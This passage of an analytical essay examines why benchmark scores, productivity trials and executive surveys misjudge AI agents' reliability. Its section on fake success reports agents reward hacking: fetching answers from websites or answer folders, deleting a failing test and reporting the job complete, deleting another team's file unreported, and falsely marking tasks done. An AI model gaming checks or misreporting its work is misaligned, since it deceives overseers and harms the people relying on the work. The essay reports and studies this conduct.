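People who build agents for real use seem to have allowed for all this. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies. They found that 68 percent of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74 percent of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Reliability was the practitioners' biggest difficulty. A short limit makes sense if errors build up from step to step. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the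 time and cannot recover from mistakes will complete ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37 percent.

These practitioners were describing the agents of 2025, and many agents now work alone for much longer. Their caution also doesn't prove that longer runs would have failed, since an agent that always stops after ten steps is never tested on longer runs. Still, a decision-maker who compares a benchmark score with a deployed agent's results may be comparing an agent working alone with one that a person checks every few minutes.

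### When the success is fake

An agent can also pass a test without trying to do the task, by taking a shortcut that defeats the test's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking, or simply cheating. When the Princeton researchers checked their own set-up, they found many cases in which an agent working on GAIA had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. The agents could also open a folder that contained the correct answers. The American standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test is supposed to imitate. The Princeton team closed these loopholes before publishing its final results.

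How much an agent cheats depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists other models' rates, including 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

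Differences between models ranked next to each other may not mean much. Faisal notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, also 4.1 percent, could plausibly be anything from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the list is far too big to be noise, and an ordinary benchmark score wouldn't reveal it. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

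These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to see whether agents would cheat, so they probably overstate how often agents cheat in daily work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported the job as complete. Most sessions presumably give an agent no failure to hide, so the rate among failed sessions would be higher. If one session in ten ended in failure, 2 percent of all sessions would be a fifth of the failed ones.

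Somebody who sees only an agent's final report can't easily tell whether the agent did the work. Suppose an airline tries two agents on a hundred refunds each. The first completes 88 and reports the other 12 as failures. The second completes 80, reports 5 failures and falsely marks 15 refunds as done. An executive reading the summary sees success rates of 88 and 95 percent and picks the second agent. An employee who opens the bookings to check whether the money went out finds rates of 88 and 80 percent and would pick the first. The false successes are also worse than the reported failures, because nobody follows them up until customers complain.

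Unlike the other effects of distance, this one can reverse a ranking. A decision-maker who knows that benchmark scores are inflated can cut every agent's score by a quarter and still choose correctly between them. A uniform discount wouldn't help with these two agents, because the worse one has the better report. Unselected results wouldn't help either if they were only the agents' own reports. The executive would need someone who knows the task to check what happened.

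Asking an agent about its work is not a good substitute for checking it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its tests of AI models' hacking ability. It defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models tested did so, and when asked about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI used another AI model to read the logs and warns that it may have missed some cases, so the true rates of cheating could be higher.

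The way an organisation accepts work may matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A manager with no time to read code would adopt roughly the same rule. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so much more often after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated after seeing one that had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. If this carries over to real deployments, a manager who unknowingly approves a few fake successes could get more of them. However, the experiments used teams of agents that could see one another's work, and many companies don't have such teams.

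### Scores that are too low

Benchmarks can also make systems look worse than they are, as SWE-bench Verified probably did for the strongest models by early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 percent of cases.

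In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so an otherwise perfect solution that used a different name would fail. In another, the original human fix corrected three separate faults and the tests checked for all three, but the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. An engineer who solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. An executive who read that score as failure on one job in five would have blamed the agent for failures largely caused by faults in the benchmark.

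But the same audit found a reason the scores were too high. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had thought almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning shows that it recalled an option from the software's later release notes. The tests required that option, but the problem description didn't specify it. Those 31 problems are worth about 6 percentage points. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so memorization could account for much of that progress, unless earlier models had memorized just as much.

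OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were again too strict, while others accepted incomplete fixes. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or because the tests checked very little.

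Finding these faults took close inspection, and the reviewers didn't fully agree. Human engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision found 200. The biggest difference was over lax tests, which make agents look better than they are. The engineers chose lax tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the AI-assisted review.

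METR's study had assumed that the SWE-bench tests seldom reject a good fix. The study's maintainers checked failed changes for 27 problems and found only one good fix that the tests had rejected. The ability of the agents tested helps reconcile the two results. Most of METR's agents were weaker than the best models of 2026, and a weak agent usually fails because its fix is wrong. As agents improve, they make fewer ordinary mistakes, and faulty problems account for a growing share of their remaining failures. A benchmark that measures mediocre agents fairly accurately can therefore underrate excellent ones.

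Faulty answer keys can also make an agent look overconfident. After Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 airline tasks with known errors, accuracy rose considerably and calibration improved for almost every agent. Some agents had been confident and right on tasks that the benchmark marked wrong.

A score also depends on the software that gives the model tools and information. In the Princeton team's earlier GAIA runs, the agents failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because someone had left out a component needed to open the files. A reader could not have known from the headline score that the model had never seen the spreadsheets. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it made a major upgrade to its set-up in February 2026, so a jump in its scores around then may partly reflect better tools as well as better models.

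The way an AI system is set up can greatly change its benchmark score. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, describes a travel-planning test on which GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary only 0.6 percent of the time. Stronger models raised this to about 10 percent, and adding separate software to check the plans against the traveller's requirements raised it to about 65 percent. An airline executive who had seen only the first figure might have ruled out automated travel planning. The practitioners who built the checking software knew why the plans failed, so they could see that much of the problem was fixable.

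## Forecasts compared with measured results

To find out how badly someone misjudges an AI system, a researcher needs that person's estimate and a measurement of the same thing. Benchmarks provide the measurement but rarely include anyone's forecast. In 2025 METR, the nonprofit that ran the merge study, asked programmers and outside experts how much time AI would save the programmers, then compared their answers with how long the work took.

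### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

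The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24 percent. After the study, which covered 246 tasks, they thought it had cut the time by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. METR also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to forecast the result.

| Group | Average estimate | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
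| Developers, before the work | 24% less time | 43 |
| Developers, after the work | 20% less time | 39 |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less time | 57 |
| Economists | 39% less time | 58 |

The outside experts' error was about a third larger than the developers' initial error, as we would expect if distance raises confidence. The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. But even if AI had slowed the developers by only 2 percent, all four estimates would have been too optimistic, and the experts would still have been 14 or 15 points further off than the developers' initial forecast.

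Most of the error was common to everyone. The developers knew the code, did the tasks themselves and spent many hours using the tools, but still got the direction of the effect wrong. That experience changed their average estimate by only four points.

The experts' individual forecasts also varied widely around the averages. The economists' forecasts ranged from 80 percent less time to 82 percent more. No machine-learning expert predicted a slowdown, but about a quarter predicted a saving of roughly 20 percent or less, which was at least as accurate as the developers' average estimate after the work. These experts weren't typical of distant decision-makers, because some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies and were close to the technology, though far from these particular projects.

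The experts probably believed their optimistic forecasts, since they had a small financial incentive to be accurate and no obvious reason to exaggerate the tools' benefits. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast, and the rest up to $100. Under the $50 scheme, a forecast that work would take 39 percent less time earned about $18.

Earlier research may have raised their expectations. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, traces the early optimism to a single finding that developers worked 55 percent faster with the assistant GitHub Copilot. GitHub's own researchers had measured this in a two-hour exercise in which 95 developers built a simple web server. The result became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature the review covers. Someone who knew the figure but not the exercise could easily have applied it to a million-line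 project, where the work is quite different.

### Seeing the failures but misjudging the time

The developers could see that the AI was unreliable. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify the code it wrote, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it by hand. But none of them could see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

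Time saved is only a proxy for reliability. Suppose a developer needs an hour to do a task by hand, and the AI produces a usable answer 44 percent of the time. If asking for the answer and checking it takes 15 minutes, and the developer does the task by hand whenever the answer is unusable, the average task takes about 49 minutes, a saving of 19 percent. If asking and checking takes 38 minutes, the average rises to about 72 minutes, which is 19 percent longer than working by hand. The AI is equally reliable in both cases, so someone who misjudges the time saved may still judge accurately how often the AI fails.

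The developers were also better at comparing tasks than at estimating the overall saving. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving fell. These subgroups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds elsewhere, the airline's employee may be able to tell which refunds the agent should handle but still misjudge how many hours it saves.

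It isn't clear why the developers misjudged the time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. In the face-detection experiment described earlier, people who corrected a system's mistakes came to think it less accurate, but these developers corrected AI code constantly and remained optimistic about the time it saved. People's judgments of a system's accuracy and of the time it saves may be largely unrelated.

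Practitioners can also underestimate how much AI helps them, as programmers using Copilot did in a controlled experiment described in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026). But optimism appears to be more common. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found the most consistently positive results in studies that asked people for their impressions, while objective measurements were more often neutral or negative.

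The 19 percent slowdown is now a dated result. It comes from 16 developers using early-2025 AI on code they knew extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might well speed up work on smaller or less familiar projects, and that better models might soon speed up these same developers.

### Developers who would not work without AI

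METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The design was much the same, but the results were different. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both 95 percent intervals include zero, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

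METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

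Missing tasks can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose developers kept one task in three out of the study, and AI would have halved the time on those. If all the tasks would have taken equally long without AI, a measured saving of 4 percent on the rest would mean an overall saving of about 19 percent.

Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves them time, since developers in the first trial, in early 2025, also believed AI was helping while it slowed them down. A better reason to think the estimates are too low is that developers in that trial could roughly tell which tasks AI suited. If developers in the later study could too, the tasks they held back were probably the ones on which AI would have saved the most time. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size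 of the change. Some developers were also running several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

The returning developers' 18 percent saving is close to the 20 percent that the original group wrongly believed they were saving. That belief was badly wrong in spring 2025 but may have become roughly right within a year, without anyone's judgment improving. An estimate of AI's usefulness has to be compared with a measurement from the same period, or it will look more or less accurate than it was.

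### METR's survey and the case for asking managers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR separates speed from value because AI can save a lot of time on tasks that were hardly worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without getting much closer to a result.

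METR doubts that the answers are accurate. It examined seven people who had reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the first trial measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's developers were different people doing different work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but both groups showed the same kind of optimism.

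METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suggests four possible reasons:

- The staff knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates towards the truth.
- They knew about the trial and lowered their estimates too far.
- Their work differs from other people's.
- They are less able to switch to the kinds of task where AI helps most.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, the staff were more accurate because they had learned that people like them tend to get this wrong. Similarly, participants in the experiment on consistently wrong assistants had to learn the right answers before they could judge the assistant. If the third or fourth explanation is right, both groups may have judged correctly. Selection could also contribute, since the outside respondents may have been unusually keen on AI. Only about 2 percent of the people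 METR emailed responded, while its own staff responded far more often. The survey didn't measure what each group gained, so it can't show which explanation is right.

METR advises AI companies that want to track these gains to survey managers or productivity researchers before individual workers. This goes against the idea that the people nearest the work judge it best. METR reasons that managers and researchers are closer to being experts on whether spending on AI tools pays off, so they might give more grounded and less biased answers, though it has not tested this.

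The case for managers is stronger where AI moves work from one person to another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. AI made coding more productive, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A programmer who writes code faster may never notice the extra hours colleagues spend reviewing it, but a manager with records of the whole team could see both.

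Managers without such records have no obvious advantage. If they rely on what their staff tell them, they will repeat their staff's errors, and if they approved the tool themselves, they have a reason to think well of it. Expertise in productivity is not enough either, because the economists in the 2025 trial, who worked from a description, had the largest average error of any group. Even good records of output can mislead. The agent in the earlier example falsely marked 15 refunds as done, and the airline's records would make it look excellent until customers complained. METR's advice therefore seems sound for a manager who has figures from before and after and wants to know whether a team is getting more done, but the employee who opens the bookings is still the person to ask how often the agent is wrong.

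At Anthropic it is possible to compare what staff reported with a record of output. In a company survey in March 2026, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a separate estimate from how much code the staff were producing. Kwa (2026) treats research as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

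research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and other work stays the same, research output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which implies that each researcher was about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa lowers this estimate to roughly 2.5 to allow for AI helping more with unimportant code.

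The survey came earlier, in the first quarter, when code output was 5.8 times its old level. For that output, the simple formula gives a gain of 2.4 times. The staff's figure of four would be right only if AI had also made their other work almost three times as productive. AI probably helped the staff a great deal, but less than they estimated. However, others at METR disagree with Kwa's estimate, which depends on its assumptions. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, as it may have done in the 2025 trial, the estimate for the second quarter falls to about two.

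### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Outsiders have recently underestimated, rather than overestimated, how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

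Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. By Todd's account, AI solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

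This is roughly the reverse of the order in METR's trial, where the people furthest from the work were the most optimistic. Access to results may explain some of the difference, because company leaders see models months before the public does, while outsiders who judge only by released models rely on older evidence. But a leader who predicts fast progress every year will look accurate in any period of fast progress, and Todd's comparison covers only one such period. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment or economic output by now. They underestimated AI's capabilities and sales more than its effect on the wider economy.

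In November 2026, several people who follow AI closely concluded that their forecasts had been too cautious. Until then, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given only a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was probably "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

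Closer access to one company prompted much of this. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November.

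How wrong those earlier forecasts were depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the central figure to 1.4. The new dates are also forecasts that nobody can check yet. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of AI surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. Both study the question closely, so distance probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

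Many AI enthusiasts suspect, plausibly, that people who know only free or older chatbots underrate current agents, but direct evidence is hard to find. In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or who used coding agents such as Claude Code, reported larger gains, but people who gain more also have more reason to keep using it. The best support is how quickly the tools improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, with help from either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using Opus 4.6. Someone who had last used Opus 4.6 would not know about that improvement. A proper test would have people predict a current agent's success rate on a set of tasks, and compare the predictions of those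 who had used different generations of AI.

### Reliability now and capability later

A person can overestimate how well an agent works today and underestimate how much better it will be in three years. Suppose the airline's executive has to decide whether the agent should take over the refunds desk next month and whether to sign a ten-year lease on a new call centre. The employee's count of ten errors in a hundred cases bears directly on the first decision. The count is much less useful for the second, because if the error rate halves every year, it will be close to one in a hundred after three years. An employee who says the agent will never be good enough is making a forecast, and checking refunds provides little training in forecasting.

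People arguing about AI often confuse how well it performs now with where AI research is heading. A reader who uses AI at work every day responded to Patel's essay by asking whether he had a "real job" using it and writing that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that he does use AI daily and has argued for a year and a half that the models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness. The reader may well be right about how AI performs in their job now, and Patel about where AI research is heading.

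Most of the forecasts that proved too pessimistic were about capability, which AI can demonstrate by solving a famous problem once. METR's time horizon is a partial exception because it also requires some reliability. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success. According to Todd, most forecasters expected the horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April, so outsiders underestimated progress on this measure too. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would still get 200 of the airline's thousand daily refunds wrong, so an executive who had been too pessimistic about the time horizon could still be too optimistic about letting the agent work unchecked.

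## Surveys and interviews of executives and workers

Few executives have made forecasts about AI that anyone later checked, so the evidence that they overrate it usually comes from surveys. In several surveys published in 2026, companies put the same questions to executives and workers, the executives gave more optimistic answers, and headlines concluded that they were out of touch. Most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the questions were about trust, time saved or general progress, and hardly any were about how often AI makes mistakes.

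### Four surveys and what they asked

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed American office workers who use AI. About a third of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with a sixth of workers who manage nobody (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of Australians that Asana, which sells software for organising work, ran at about the same time. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* describes a survey by Section, an AI consulting company, on time saved. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026) covers a survey by WalkMe, whose software guides employees through other programs.

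| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Executives | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 5,002 US office workers who use AI | Trusting AI more than their own judgment | 32.8% (managers 34.8%) | 16.3% |
| Asana | 300 senior decision-makers and 700 knowledge workers in Australia | How well their organisation puts AI to work, out of 100 | 75.2 | 58.2 |
| Section | 5,000 white-collar workers at large companies in the US, UK and Canada | Time AI saves them each week | Over 40% save more than 8 hours | Two-thirds save 2 hours or less |
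| WalkMe | 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries | Trusting AI for complex, business-critical decisions | 61% | 9% |

Answers to Charter's question depend on the respondent's own expertise as well as their view of the AI. Suppose the airline's executive and the employee agree that a chatbot answers 85 percent of questions about fare rules correctly. The employee would get 95 percent right and should trust their own judgment over the chatbot's, while the executive might get 60 percent right and should trust the chatbot. They would give Charter opposite answers because the executive knows less about fare rules, not because that lack of expertise has distorted the executive's view of the chatbot.

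Charter also found that executives were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). This is harder to excuse, since an executive who believed the chatbot over the employee about fare rules would be choosing the worse source. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, gave the example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on it, although she knows the context and spent weeks on the work. Still, nobody checked whether the colleagues Charter's executives had in mind were more accurate than the AI. Peck adds that the survey measured only reported trust, not whether people follow AI's advice on important decisions. The executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price did change their forecasts, however.

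The wording of survey questions makes a big difference. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American workers by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés. In that survey, 97 percent said they turn first to human judgment, either their own or a colleague's, which leaves 3 percent who start with AI. In Charter's survey, about 24 percent of all respondents trusted AI over themselves. Charter left out people who don't use AI, which accounts for some of the difference. But someone who thinks a problem through first and then defers to the chatbot could honestly give both answers.

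The executives in Asana's survey were partly rating their own work, because the score combines answers about the conditions for using AI well, and senior decision-makers are largely responsible for those conditions. They might rate other things they oversee, such as the training budget, just as generously. Asana also sampled executives and workers separately, so the two groups mostly came from different organisations, and nobody audited the scores.

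The gap between executives' and workers' scores in Asana's results was 11.6 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones, according to Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026). If both groups of organisations had the same mix of executives and workers, the published scores imply that workers were less positive in the larger organisations (about 55, compared with 61 in the smaller ones), while executives were more positive (about 77, compared with 73). We would roughly expect this if distance raises confidence, because large organisations put more layers between executives and workers.

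Executives were also more likely than workers to say that leadership had full visibility into how staff use AI (61 percent compared with 36 percent). But 72 percent of executives also said that staff use AI tools the organisation hasn't approved, so at least 33 percent must have said both. These executives may know about the unapproved tools and tolerate them. Only about half of workers said that staff use unapproved tools, perhaps because some didn't want to admit it.

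All these companies benefit when employers worry about a gap. Asana's regional manager concludes that AI needs context about an organisation's goals, people and workflows, the sort of information Asana's software keeps. WalkMe reports that 40 percent of spending on digital projects underperforms because staff don't adopt the tools, and it sells help with adoption. Section reports that most workers are poor at using AI, and it sells advice and a way to measure their skills. Charter has a weaker interest, but it runs a summit on leading with AI, and a striking number attracts attention. The figures may still be accurate, but these interests probably affect which questions a company asks and which answers it puts in its press release, so readers may see only the widest gaps.

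### Executives who report almost no effect

Executives sound much less excited in the most careful of these surveys. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's American panel and the Bank of England's British panel recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them.

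Those precautions matter because paid online surveys of small groups such as executives attract impostors. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate that impostors can make up as much as 80 percent of respondents. Asana recruited its respondents through Dynata, a commercial survey panel, though this doesn't show that impostors took part. Impostors would shrink the measured gap between executives and workers if they answered like ordinary workers, and widen it if they ticked favourable answers to finish quickly.

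About 69 percent of the companies used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and more than a quarter of them never used it. Around nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their company's employment over the past three years, and about as many said it had not affected productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent.

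American executives' judgment of AI doesn't look inflated, at least about the past. Economists asked them and about 3,000 American employees the same questions. Executives said AI had raised productivity at their firms by 0.24 percent, while employees said 0.49 percent. Executives were more optimistic about the next three years, expecting a gain of 2.25 percent, compared with 0.92 percent among employees.

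The executives' forecast, an average gain of 1.4 percent over three years or just under half a percent a year, is also within the range of economists' estimates. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.66 percent over a decade and Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. (Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, a narrower measure than output per worker.) The executives also have a decent forecasting record, though their forecasts are too extreme. Companies whose executives predicted sales growth 10 points higher than others went on to grow about 5 points faster.

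The average forecast is low partly because of how the survey recorded answers. Executives chose from five options, and the economists counted the top one, any gain above 5 percent, as 7.5 percent. About 12 percent of executives chose that option for future productivity. If they had gains of 20 percent in mind, the average forecast would be about 2.9 percent instead of 1.4 percent.

Finance chiefs reported larger gains when another survey, conducted at about the same time, asked them directly about labour productivity. The nearly 750 surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) said that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI imply gains of only about 0.4 to 0.8 percent, depending on the industry. Baslandze and colleagues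 think the extra revenue is probably still to come, and that AI has improved quality in ways that sales don't yet reflect. The gap could also arise because executives overestimate AI's benefits, and the survey is some of the better evidence that they do, although it isn't conclusive.

The figures on time are even harder to reconcile. More than 40 percent of Section's executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, but only 7 percent of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it for more than five. Company size doesn't obviously explain the gap. Section surveyed only companies with at least 1,000 employees, but British executives at larger companies used AI slightly less than those at smaller ones. Many of Section's executives may have overestimated the saving, as METR's developers did, or the two surveys may have reached very different people. Some people may save far more time than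 they spend using AI, especially if an agent keeps working while they do something else, but that seems a less likely explanation.

In *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI* (Zillman, 2026), Nicholas Bloom, an economist who co-wrote *Firm Data on AI*, offers two explanations for why executives and employees disagree about the future. Either employees are realistic and their bosses have fallen for the hype, or employees don't see the whole picture. Bloom leans towards the second and suspects that executives are "probably more correct". One executive told him that while employees talked about AI making their work more efficient, the executive was wondering whether to get rid of them or reshape the division.

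Executives can be the closer group, as in Bloom's example. American employees expected AI to raise employment at their companies by about 0.5 percent over three years, while executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2 percent. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast partly reflects their plans. They could correctly forecast the job cuts even if they misjudge whether the agent can do the work of the people who leave.

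Other surveys show the gap reversed. Atlassian's *The AI Collaboration Index* (2025) surveyed 180 executives at large American companies and 12,000 knowledge workers. Of the executives, 96 percent said that AI had not delivered a meaningful return on investment, while the workers said it made them 33 percent more productive. Atlassian sells software for teams, so it also has an interest in the subject. Platformer reports a survey of 4,454 chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56 percent said that their companies were getting nothing out of AI. On their own, these two surveys could suggest that distance makes executives too pessimistic.

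### Explanations other than distance

Where executives are more positive about AI than workers, they may be using it for different tasks. Elliott told Batchelder that AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which are much of what a leader needs, whereas workers deal with specifics, where its gaps show. If an AI system gets 97 percent of summaries right but 85 percent of refunds, an executive who uses it for summaries and an employee who uses it for refunds can hold very different opinions of it and both be correct.

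The executive's only mistake is to assume that the AI handles refunds as easily as summaries. Elliott described technology executives who use AI to build a prototype over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it quickly into a working product, not realizing how much harder that is. Vafa and colleagues found the same kind of reasoning in the lab, where people who had seen a model answer one question expected too much of it on another. The difference in tasks may therefore be one of the ways distance distorts people's judgment, and not an entirely separate explanation.

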